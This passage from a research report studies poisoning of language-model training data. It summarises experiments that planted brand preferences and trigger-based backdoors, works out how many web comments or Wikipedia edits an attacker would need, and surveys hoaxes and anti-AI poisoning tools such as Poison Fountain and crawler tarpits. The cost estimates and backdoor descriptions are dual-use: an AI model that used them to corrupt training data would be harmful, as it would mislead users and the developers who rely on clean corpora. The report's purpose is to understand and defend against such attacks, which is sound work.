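| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5, then 4.2 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 19.6, then 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1, then 1.5 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 20.7, then 0.9 |
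| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 19.0, then 2.6 |

Clean models favoured the planted company in 52% to 55% of tests before the conversations, close to chance. At the lowest rate, the poison raised this to about 64% in the largest model. A hundred times as much poison raised it only to about 72%, so the lowest rate produced most of the increase.

The clean conversations then removed most of the shift. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 exchanges per pair of companies, so the two or three points that remained in the larger models may be partly noise. In the 709-million model, for instance, the highest rate left a smaller shift than the lowest. The test also compares only the probabilities of ready-made sentences, so a shift of two points might never show in what a chatbot writes.

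These results come from poison formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily find and remove. Unlabelled text would be the hardest for a developer to spot. When Graf and colleagues planted the same claims in that form at the highest rate, the base models shifted almost as much. But later training on clean conversations erased the effect of this text most completely, leaving shifts of 0.1 and −0.3 points in the two largest models, which is effectively zero.

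### How much survives later training

More of the poison survived in Zhang's models than in Graf's, even though Zhang's went through more post-training, with an added stage that used pairs of better and worse answers. The models still produced gibberish after a trigger, sometimes in response to every prompt, and a backdoor that made them repeat their private instructions also persisted. Only one of the four attacks failed, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Its trigger often made the model incoherent but not measurably less safe.

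It is hard to say why the two teams' results on preferences differ. Zhang's largest model had five times as many parameters as Graf's, and the teams post-trained on different conversations. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on only about 5% of the text that a full Olmo run used at the time, and training on more clean text might weaken or strengthen a planted preference.

Other experiments show that how well a backdoor survives depends on what the later training contains. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted in the example conversations worked more than 90% of the time, but clean training on pairs of better and worse answers disabled it. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via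 Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors in AI agents through three stages of post-training. The section on criminals and intelligence services discusses these backdoors further.

An effect that seems to have gone may also come back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit (2026) planted leaked test questions early in a further round of pretraining. The leak raised the models' test scores at first, and the advantage shrank as clean training continued. The effect of the leak then reappeared after post-training on clean data. The study did not use propaganda or try to bias a model, but its result is a reason not to treat a small shift at one stage of training as proof that the weights no longer hold the planted text.

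### What the numbers imply for an attacker who writes comments

Suppose an attacker wants to plant the gibberish backdoor by commenting on web pages. If the corpus has to contain 250 poisoned documents and the attacker picks crawled pages at random, the number of pages to try is

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000.

Most of these pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. An attacker limited to pages that accept comments without an account would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily handle such volumes.

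The figure is probably too low, because it combines two measurements made on different kinds of text. The poisoned documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment like those in Graf's has about 50. To supply the same 420,000 tokens, the attacker would need 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to post about 210,000. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poison, in which case 250 short comments might be enough, but they did not test documents that short. Graf's team also measured how often fluent questions and answers survived. Gibberish would probably survive less often, both under ordinary filters and when developers have a language model rewrite their web text, a practice covered later with other defences.

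Shifting a preference takes more. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the 1.3-billion model's 52 billion training tokens included 520,000 planted ones. At about 50 tokens each, that is some 10,000 comments in the corpus. The attacker would have to try

10,000 / 0.0013 ≈ 7.7 million pages,

or nearly 8 million, and would post about 260,000 comments. For this effort the base model would favour the attacker's brand in about 64% of tests instead of 53%, and after the clean conversations in about 54% instead of 51%. A model this small is also not one that many customers would consult about cars.

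Neither calculation covers attackers who own a website, who can publish longer documents without anyone's permission. As a very rough guide, one page capture in eighty reached the final Olmo 3 dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to publish 20,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, though original, well-written pages in English should get in more often than the average capture.

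### Count or rate

Applying these figures to the models people use requires knowing whether belief manipulation depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus. Souly's backdoors depend on the number, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but it is unsettled whether the same is true of beliefs.

Alber and colleagues assumed that the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the training data. TechSpot quotes their estimate that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is their 2,000 articles multiplied by 20, because the corpus is 20 times as large.

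In Graf's results, the number of planted tokens explains the shift better than their rate does, but not completely. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3 points in the smallest base model to 11 in the largest, though it should have been about the same in all of them if only the rate mattered. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, and shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. But the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 points with 520,000. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of clean text, because the larger models always trained on more clean text. A better test would keep the model and the planted text the same and vary only the clean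 text, as Souly and colleagues did with some of their backdoored models.

The planted share of the corpus may matter more for beliefs than for backdoors, because a larger corpus contains more comparisons of Renault and Citroën but hardly any more text containing a made-up trigger. If so, the effect on a belief depends on the planted share of the text about that subject, and obscure subjects should be the easiest to poison.

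*Layer of Truth* (2025) gives some evidence against that last prediction. Researchers continued pretraining existing models on text with wrong answers, such as "ball" where the right answer was "puck". The models' answers shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialised ones. They switched abruptly from right to wrong between one checkpoint and the next, and when all the new text was poisoned, a visible shift appeared after only about 100,000 tokens. However, an attacker can rarely supply all of a model's latest training text, and in ordinary pretraining the poison would be scattered among trillions of clean tokens.

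Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens are more than a hundred times the 52 billion in Graf's largest experiment. If an attack's success depends on the number of planted tokens, about 260,000 posted comments would still be enough. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the attacker would need 0.001%, or 59 million tokens, which would take about 30 million posted comments. A single crawl contains only about 70 million pages with comments.

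The marketer in the earlier example had $5,000 to spend on training data. Spread over 260,000 comments, that is about two cents each, which might be enough for automated posting. Spread over 30 million, it is less than a fiftieth of a cent each, not counting the harm to the company if someone traces the campaign back to it. If the effect depends on the proportion of planted text in the training data, ordinary businesses mostly can't change the preferences of large models, but organisations that already publish on an enormous scale for other reasons, such as state propaganda networks, still could. If it depends on the number of planted comments, a small, patient agency could try it, and larger training corpora would offer no protection.

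For degradation without a trigger, the evidence points to the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and measured how much worse the poisoned one predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted constants whose values changed with model size and training length.

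In a simple theory, the exponent a should be 2. A fully trained model's weights are at a minimum of its error, so a small change to them raises the error in proportion to the square of the change. Poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the rare examples from which a model learns much of what it knows. In their theory the exponent can fall below 2, which makes small amounts of poison more harmful than the simple theory predicts.

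Even so, the damage shrinks with the poison rate, and these experiments had to use higher rates than backdoor experiments do. Poisoning just 0.1% of Olmo 3's training text would take 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3 billion posted comments. Making a large model worse in general would take far more text than attackers could plausibly post, but a few hundred documents might be enough to make it fail on a phrase they choose.

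## Vandals and hoaxers on Wikipedia

People were damaging Wikipedia long before anyone trained a language model on it. The site keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can count the damaging edits and measure how long they lasted. Few of the people who made them were attackers in the sense used here, since they wrote for human readers. But anyone trying to reach a model through Wikipedia would have to get past the same editors, so the successes and failures of vandals and hoaxers are a good guide to which kinds of text would end up in a corpus.

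People who corrupt Wikipedia articles have different aims. A passing vandal types an insult into an article and leaves. A committed troll comes back for months to harass other editors. A hoaxer invents something and wants people to believe it, while a paid or partisan editor serves a client or a cause and needs the text to stay up.

### Why people do it

Shachaf and Hara (2010), in *Beyond vandalism*, interviewed eight administrators of the Hebrew Wikipedia by email about its trolls. The administrators named 11, and the researchers studied four in detail by reading what those trolls had written on the site. One kept adding material about porn stars against the community's wishes, and when editors removed it, he moved it to his profile page and tried to get Google to show it. Another rarely edited articles and spent his time arguing about whether administrators should block people. A third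 was a respected contributor on Harry Potter who also opened extra accounts, each named after the damage he was about to do. The fourth wrote badly about wrestling and threatened the family of the administrator who blocked him.

The administrators most often put this behaviour down to boredom. They also mentioned attention-seeking, revenge on the community, and pleasure in upsetting people. Two said they had never seen trolls work together.

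Shachaf and Hara did not interview any trolls, who are hard to find and whom administrators block quickly. Some administrators objected to the study because they thought attention would encourage more trolling. The motives are therefore guesses by the people who cleaned up after the trolls on one small Wikipedia. The conclusion that trolls share no ideology is also weaker than it looks, because the administrators did not count people with good intentions as trolls. They thought at least three of the 11 did have an ideology, but none of those three was among the four cases. Two of the three had once been administrators themselves.

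Still, vandals' behaviour is consistent with boredom and a desire for attention. Champion (2020), in *Characterizing Online Vandalism*, treats vandalism as a rational choice and points out that it gives the vandal "asymmetric power", since one person can spoil in seconds what others took hours to write. Like the pranksters discussed earlier, vandals find the act itself rewarding.

### How long damage stays up

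In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) examined 58 million versions of English Wikipedia articles up to October 2006 and found 2.1 million incidents of damage. They estimated that editors repaired 42% of the incidents before a second reader saw them, while about 11% lasted for more than 100 views and 0.06% for more than 10,000.

Some of the damage that lasted was obvious. Someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours while readers opened it 120,000 times. Editors rarely worked on that article, so perhaps none of those readers knew how to restore it. A vandal also replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin with false text. The next editor removed the false text but forgot to restore the original, which stayed missing for three months.

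Three judges also sorted 308 incidents by type, with some incidents counting under more than one. About 53% involved nonsense, 28% offensive text and 20% misinformation. The judges found misinformation hard to recognise, with at least two of them seeing it in 62 incidents but only one seeing it in another 64. Priedhorsky and colleagues could count damage only if an editor later undid it and, in most cases, left a comment calling it a repair. Their figures would miss a wrong date that nobody noticed, so the true share of misinformation must be higher, though it is impossible to say by how much.

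The chance that a reader would see a damaged page rose steeply until mid-2006, then fell after volunteers began running bots that undo vandalism automatically. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied what happened when ClueBot NG, one of the most active of these bots, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, each time for days or weeks. While it was down, damaging edits took almost twice as long to disappear, though human editors did eventually find them.

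These were accidental experiments, and the site has changed since. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the number of active administrators on English Wikipedia had fallen to 411, a record low. Ordinary editors can undo vandalism too, but only administrators can block the accounts responsible, so a long bot failure might do more harm now than it did in 2011.

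Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 hoaxes, which are articles about invented people, places and events, that English Wikipedia's editors had found and deleted. Volunteers check new articles, usually within an hour of their creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check, but about 1% survived for more than a year.

A hoax that survives its first day becomes much less likely to be removed. It then has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The risk of removal falls partly because the clumsy hoaxes have already gone, and partly because nobody is scheduled to check again. Editors gave an official "good article" rating to an article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war in India that never took place, and it kept that rating for about five years.

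Kumar and colleagues could study only hoaxes that somebody had caught, and they left out false sentences in otherwise accurate articles because Wikipedia has no label for them. They ran a classifier over the site's history and found hoaxes that editors had missed.

### What a snapshot would catch

A snapshot copies an article once, however many people read it, so how long the text stays up matters more to a training corpus than how many views it gets. If snapshots come once a month, an edit made at a random moment and undone after three minutes has about a 1 in 14,400 chance of being captured. The table extends this calculation to longer periods and shows the survival of the hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied, measured from patrol until someone flagged them.

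| Time the text stays up | Chance of being in a monthly snapshot | Hoaxes that lasted longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 720 | 10% |
| 1 day | 1 in 30 | 8% |
| 1 week | About 1 in 4 | 6% |
| 1 month | Certain | 4% |

Together, the columns give a rough estimate that about one hoax in twenty would still be live and unflagged when a monthly snapshot was taken. That is hundreds of times the chance that the snapshot would capture an obscenity that stayed up for three minutes.

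Motive explains much of this difference. Vandals want an immediate reaction, so they write something conspicuous, preferably where many people will see it. Conspicuous text is the easiest for bots to recognise and the most likely to annoy a reader into fixing it. Carlini and colleagues showed that a snapshot can capture a bad edit before anyone reverts it if the edit is timed just beforehand, but vandals have no reason to do this because the joke is for people looking at the page now. Hoaxers want to be believed, so they do better with dull prose on an obscure subject, which attracts little attention and enters another snapshot every month it stays up.

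If bots fail and vandalism stays up twice as long, a snapshot will contain roughly twice as much of it. Even then, the chance that the snapshot captures a single edit that normally lasts three minutes rises to only about 1 in 7,200.

### Editors with a client or a cause

Paid editors have a stronger reason than hoaxers to avoid attention, because the client loses money and reputation if anyone finds out. The journalist Claire Wilmot, in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, describes a January 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom. The newsroom reported that Portland Communications, a London public-relations firm, had hired middlemen to alter clients' Wikipedia pages without disclosing this, in breach of the site's terms. The Jerusalem Post adds that the alleged clients included Qatar, which hired the firm in 2013,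 when the coming World Cup had drawn attention to the country's human rights record.

Much of this work seems to have involved removing material. *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations from the page on AGRA, an organisation that promotes industrial farming in Africa. Wikipedia eventually banned a network of 26 accounts, apparently run by one person, on suspicion of paid editing. The AGRA edits were undone after the investigation exposed them.

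Removing criticism from a Wikipedia article can bias a corpus in a way that is hard to detect, whether or not anyone intends it, because a developer who checks the article for false statements will find none. The corpus may still contain the criticism from other websites, but it will be missing from the source that developers trust most. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them. This is plausible, but the known cases are the ones somebody did notice, so they don't show how many others there are.

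### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

If quiet, patient edits last longest, they should last longer still where the editors who would undo them are few or have lost control. Croatian Wikipedia is a test case. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators ran it from at least 2011 until 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors corrected an article, the administrators reversed the corrections and often banned those editors.

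One affected article was about Jasenovac, a concentration camp where Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime murdered people during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave denialists' low death tolls the same weight as historians' estimates.

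The usual figures for how quickly damage is removed don't apply to Croatian Wikipedia in those years, because the people in charge of removing the damage had put it there. Any snapshot taken then would have included their version of history.

Outside help came slowly. Editors had complained publicly in 2013, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published its assessment only in 2021, after volunteers had forced out many of the administrators. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quotes the assessment on the "evident failure" of the public complaints process to fix the problem.

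Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia communities and concluded that three conditions had combined to make the Croatian one vulnerable to capture: it was an attractive target, it had been slow to admit new people to its most senior positions, and it relied on personal relationships more than formal rules. Small size alone does not explain the capture, since Bosnian Wikipedia had not been captured despite averaging 44 active editors a month, compared with 181 on Croatian Wikipedia.

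The contrast between Croatian Wikipedia and Serbian Wikipedia, their example of a community that had mostly resisted capture, now looks less clear. In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six prominent Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects. Magazines in Belgrade had accused the site of nationalist and pro-government bias. But the Foundation gave no reasons for the bans, and an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection to one another and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The bans are therefore weak evidence that Serbian Wikipedia was captured too.

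### One hoaxer's invented Russia

The Zhemao case shows how much false text one person can add to Wikipedia without controlling the site. Starting in 2010, a woman using the name Zhemao wrote several million words of invented history on Chinese Wikipedia, most of it about medieval Russia. She created 206 articles and added to hundreds more. According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, she used at least four accounts to lend one another credibility and claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history.

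Her best-known invention was a silver mine at Kashin, a real Russian town. In her account, 40,000 people worked at the mine and two principalities fought over it for nearly two centuries. Bots and patrollers had missed the hoax for more than ten years when Yifan, a fantasy novelist, came across it while looking for ideas. He noticed that the Russian articles on the same subjects were shorter or did not exist, and that a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

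Zhemao's stated motive does not fit neatly into the usual categories. In an apology, she wrote that she was a housewife without a degree who had wanted to learn about history. She said she had invented most of the later articles to fill gaps left by the first ones, and could not bring herself to delete them. There is no sign that she wanted money or political influence, or that she had language models in mind. If she is telling the truth, the patience needed to sustain a hoax can come from enjoying the work, and an attacker profile based only on budget would have missed her.

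Editors have since deleted most of the articles, but they warned that her stories might have spread to other platforms. Much smaller hoaxes have spread beyond Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues mention Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god who appeared in at least one non-fiction book before anyone exposed the article. Duplicate removal would not catch an author's paraphrase of a hoax, so a corpus could include the false claim even if its makers excluded Wikipedia. Accepting only edits that had stayed up for a while, one of the snapshot defences discussed later, would stop most vandalism, but Zhemao's articles would have passed easily.

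### Articles written by machines

A language model could now write Zhemao's several million words in days. Most of the available evidence, however, concerns careless use of AI rather than deliberate hoaxes. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps new editors contribute to Wikipedia, ran an AI detector over the 3,078 articles that its programmes had produced since 2022. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector flagged 178 of them (about 6%), none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles. By mid-2026, the organisation was still running new edits through the detector, and its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes unverifiable text as a central concern.

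The effect looks smaller across the whole site. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of language models at about 1% in certain article categories. Well-meaning people can still introduce errors this way. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* found that translators who relied on chatbots had done so. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write articles, except for light copyediting and translation. A hoaxer will presumably ignore the ban, but it lets editors remove suspicious text without first proving it false.

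The main danger is that hoaxers can use machines to produce the right style without effort. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, who present a collection of 311 hoax articles in *HOAXPEDIA*, note that hoaxes are hard to detect because they often follow Wikipedia's style guidelines. People rely heavily on style. When Kumar and colleagues showed volunteers a hoax beside a genuine article, the volunteers identified the hoax only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

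Their classifier scored 86% on the same pairs because it also used information from outside the article. Genuine subjects usually have mentions elsewhere on Wikipedia before they get their own article, and the people who write genuine articles usually have a long editing history. Hoaxers tend to register an account for the purpose. A language model makes it easier to write a convincing article, but it does not supply an account with years of useful edits. It could help someone build one, so editing history may become a less reliable signal.

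### Whether this can change a model

Ordinary vandals almost certainly cannot make a model noticeably worse. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that 0.67% of article views in October 2006 were of damaged pages. Suppose that the same share of Wikipedia's text is damaged in a snapshot today, which is probably far too high, since most vandalised articles are still mostly intact. Wikipedia makes up 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, so damaged articles would supply

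0.0067 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0000027, or 0.00027%

of the training tokens. Even if vandals replaced every article with nonsense, they would reach only 0.04%.

Some developers use much more Wikipedia text than this. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the earlier Olmo corpus that Zhang and colleagues considered, about a hundred times as much, and the same calculation then gives 0.03%. That is above the 0.001% at which Graf and colleagues saw a base model's preferences shift. But their planted text all favoured the same companies, whereas vandals write unrelated insults and nonsense in unrelated articles, so the mixture would not push a model in one direction.

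Planting a backdoor would take someone far more organised than a vandal or hoaxer. A well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of getting into a snapshot, so an attacker would have to make about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned documents into it. Each edit would contain the kind of gibberish that bots are good at finding, and administrators would start blocking the accounts long before the attacker finished.

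Hoaxers and partisan editors have a better chance, but only on particular subjects. Zhemao wrote far more than the 420,000 tokens that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiments, but she spread them over many invented facts, most of which probably appeared in only a few articles. A model might not learn about the Kashin silver mine from so few mentions. If it did, little other text would contradict her, because the mine was a data void she had created.

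Much more text was available to counter the Jasenovac article, since historians and other Wikipedias had written about the camp at length. An English-only corpus would have excluded the Croatian version. Wikipedia would probably make up a larger share of the training text for a model built mainly for Croatian, so ten years of biased articles might well affect its answers. To find out, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on a 2019 snapshot and the other on the same articles after editors had corrected them.

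## Protesters and pranksters who want models to fail

Some people plant text because they want AI systems to fail, unlike Wikipedia's vandals and hoaxers, who write for human readers and affect models only by accident. Some hope to slow or stop AI development, some want to punish companies for copying their work without permission, and others find it funny when a chatbot repeats nonsense. One person can have all these motives, but they lead to different behaviour. Someone who wants to stop AI has reason to damage every model, someone who objects to scraping has no reason to target a company that asks first, and a prankster needs only one chatbot answer that is funny enough to share.

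Even among AI's opponents, few are interested in data poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that support, oppose or discuss AI. The researchers found 3,312 posts that proposed, shared or seriously discussed an action against AI, and only 151 of these (4.6%) involved data poisoning. Software that alters pictures to protect them from image models was far more popular. The 4.6% is rough because the search relied on keywords and missed most actions that didn't involve a named tool.

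### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is a web service that generates corrupted text and computer code. Its operators ask website owners to pass this output on to AI crawlers. On the project's website, quoted by Futurism, they say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody could stop a technology already available worldwide and that "what's left is weapons".

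The same anonymous source said that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but the claim rests on that one person's word. The project's Reddit forum looks more like the work of one enthusiast. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the service's developer wrote 54% of its posts and 23% of its comments. The developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator there between February and June 2026.

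The October 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor inspired Poison Fountain. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* mentions that the project draws on research into small amounts of malicious data, and The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a "Poison Fountain"* traces it to an Anthropic paper. But the finding doesn't apply well to Poison Fountain, because Souly's poisoned documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's contain unrelated mistakes and no trigger.

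A commenter made this objection when atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Another commenter shared a sample, a program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about a thousand too many, and subtracted the satellite's altitude where it should have added it. A model trained on this program would also be trained on a great many documents that give the correct radius.

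Much of the supposed poison contains no apparent errors. Three members of Zhang and Jiang's team checked 322 of the service's documents for false facts, broken logic and misused or invented programming functions, and found at least one such error in only 68% of them.

### The PoisonAI forum and the rabies story

The PoisonAI forum on Reddit is much more light-hearted. It opened in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to Gray. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls it practically an inside joke. Its members post absurd news, such as a ruling by US food regulators that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup, hoping that AI systems will repeat it.

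The forum's best-known success was the story of Donald Trump's death from rabies, which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated in June 2026. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, puts the error down partly to poisoned training data. But the answer appeared within weeks of the supposed death, too soon for training to explain it, and other evidence also points to retrieval:

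- DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that the feature, Search Assist, scans the web for relevant pages, writes an answer from them and links to one or two of them.
- The false answer had such links. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that it cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated report from ABC News.
- DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, as Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, points out. It could still correct the answer quickly, which it could hardly have done if the story had been in the weights.

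A search tool that ignored the forum full of jokes could still have repeated the story, because the WKNA49 article presented it as news.

Reddit has taken no action against the forum. Its rules prohibit AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but a spokesperson told Gray that PoisonAI "is clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading. That is reasonable for people who read the forum, since few of them will believe that a vice president is 205 years old. But a search summary can repeat the claim, without the clues that it is a joke, to people who may never see the forum.

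### Protecting pictures and trapping crawlers

People who object to scraping mostly use tools that protect their own work. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that an image model will misread the artist's style. Nightshade, from the same research group, makes a model misread what the picture shows. Ben Zhao, who leads the group, told Communications of the ACM that a model trained on enough altered pictures of cats will draw dogs when someone asks for a cat. Zhao sees Nightshade as a form of copyright protection that would make training on unlicensed pictures too risky. It can work without ruining any model, as long as it makes scraping cost more than a licence.

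Nightshade can work under favourable conditions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 100 altered pictures can corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws for a particular prompt. They also cite later studies in which such protections weakened once model trainers adapted to them or applied simple preprocessing. This is a serious problem for artists, because they can't update the protection on a picture that someone has already copied, while the methods for defeating it improve. Demand for protection was high, with 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, but the downloads don't measure how many people it protected. The results also come from image models, so they provide little evidence about models trained on text.

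Website owners have built traps for crawlers. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes how a developer named Aaron created Nepenthes after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times. He wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers should leave alone. Nepenthes sends crawlers into an endless maze of linked pages filled with gibberish. A program generates the gibberish by picking each word according to which words usually follow the ones before it, so short phrases may look sensible but the text as a whole is meaningless.

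These traps can waste a crawler's time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of a similar trap, Iocaine, and on an ordinary site whose pages had the same size and number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler that limits the number of pages it visits per site would waste much less time.

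*Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for the forum software Discourse, serves Poison Fountain's material but by default lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt as off limits, so crawlers that obey the file never collect them. This suits a site owner who wants to punish crawlers that ignore it, but it defeats Poison Fountain's aim of damaging AI in general, since a company can avoid the poison by following the rules. Some companies won't follow them, as the title of *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) suggests.

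Other sites set no such limit. Poison Fountain's own feed has no working robots.txt, because it returns generated material at every address, including the one for robots.txt. The public maze run by Nepenthes's developer is also open to crawlers, so it catches those that obey robots.txt as well as those that ignore it.

### Data strikes and collective action

Social scientists have a more general theory of how users might put pressure on AI companies. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this theory to work on "data leverage", the idea that people can influence a company's algorithms through the data they supply. Users can withhold their data in a data strike, or agree together to change it, which Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues formalised in 2023 as algorithmic collective action.

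*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulates two groups that each add their own signal to résumés used to train a model that predicts a candidate's role. Each group wants the trained model to assign any résumé with its signal to a role the group chose. This is technically a backdoor, though the people planting it might be job applicants trying to get past an unfair filter.

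A group that supplies a good share of the résumés on one hiring site has far more influence there than it would have over a web corpus of several trillion tokens. Protesters also face a free-rider problem. If a strike forces AI companies to pay writers, those who took no part get paid too, so each writer has a reason to leave the strike to others.

Pranksters mostly avoid this problem because only those who join in enjoy the joke. That may help explain why PoisonAI attracted tens of thousands of followers in a few months, while Poison Fountain's forum depended heavily on its developer.

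The largest data strike so far, in which website owners block AI crawlers, has needed little organisation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite figures showing that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a public corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Blocking takes a website owner very little effort and, unlike poisoning, puts nothing false on the web. A later section on defences covers whether developers honour these refusals.

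### Whether a campaign could ruin a large model

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) says the movement aims to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. To judge whether this is realistic, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for material from these tools. They then ran samples of each tool's output through three public procedures for filtering web text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM). The table shows the results; Poison Fountain's survival rates are based only on text.

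| Material | Distinct documents in Common Crawl | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes | 495 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 4,353 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | Not applicable | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the filtering procedures more often than ordinary pages did, partly because most ordinary pages aren't in English. Whether a page passed depended on its format and never on its errors. A blogger's home-made trap added another 55 documents to the archive, and these passed FineWeb's filters 69% of the time although their text was meaningless.

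All the archived documents came from sites run by the tools' own developers. The researchers found one independent site that relayed Poison Fountain's material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. They could check only disclosed addresses, and AI companies' private crawlers may have collected more. Still, they found very little archived material from a campaign that had run for six months and was meant to cover the web.

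Suppose that each of the 4,917 documents contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess. Together they would supply

4,917 × 1,000 / 5.9 trillion ≈ 0.00008%

of the tokens in a training run the size of Olmo 3's, even if no filter removed any of them. In practice, filters would remove nearly all of them. The researchers searched two of FineWeb's 2025 crawls, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page from Nepenthes.

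Models can also tolerate a great deal of junk. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), making 5% of the training data random noise raised the model's prediction error by only 0.2%, and training didn't collapse even at 20%. For Olmo 3, 5% would be about 295 billion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments with up to eight times as much junk as original text. Small models performed worse, but large enough ones matched models trained without the junk.

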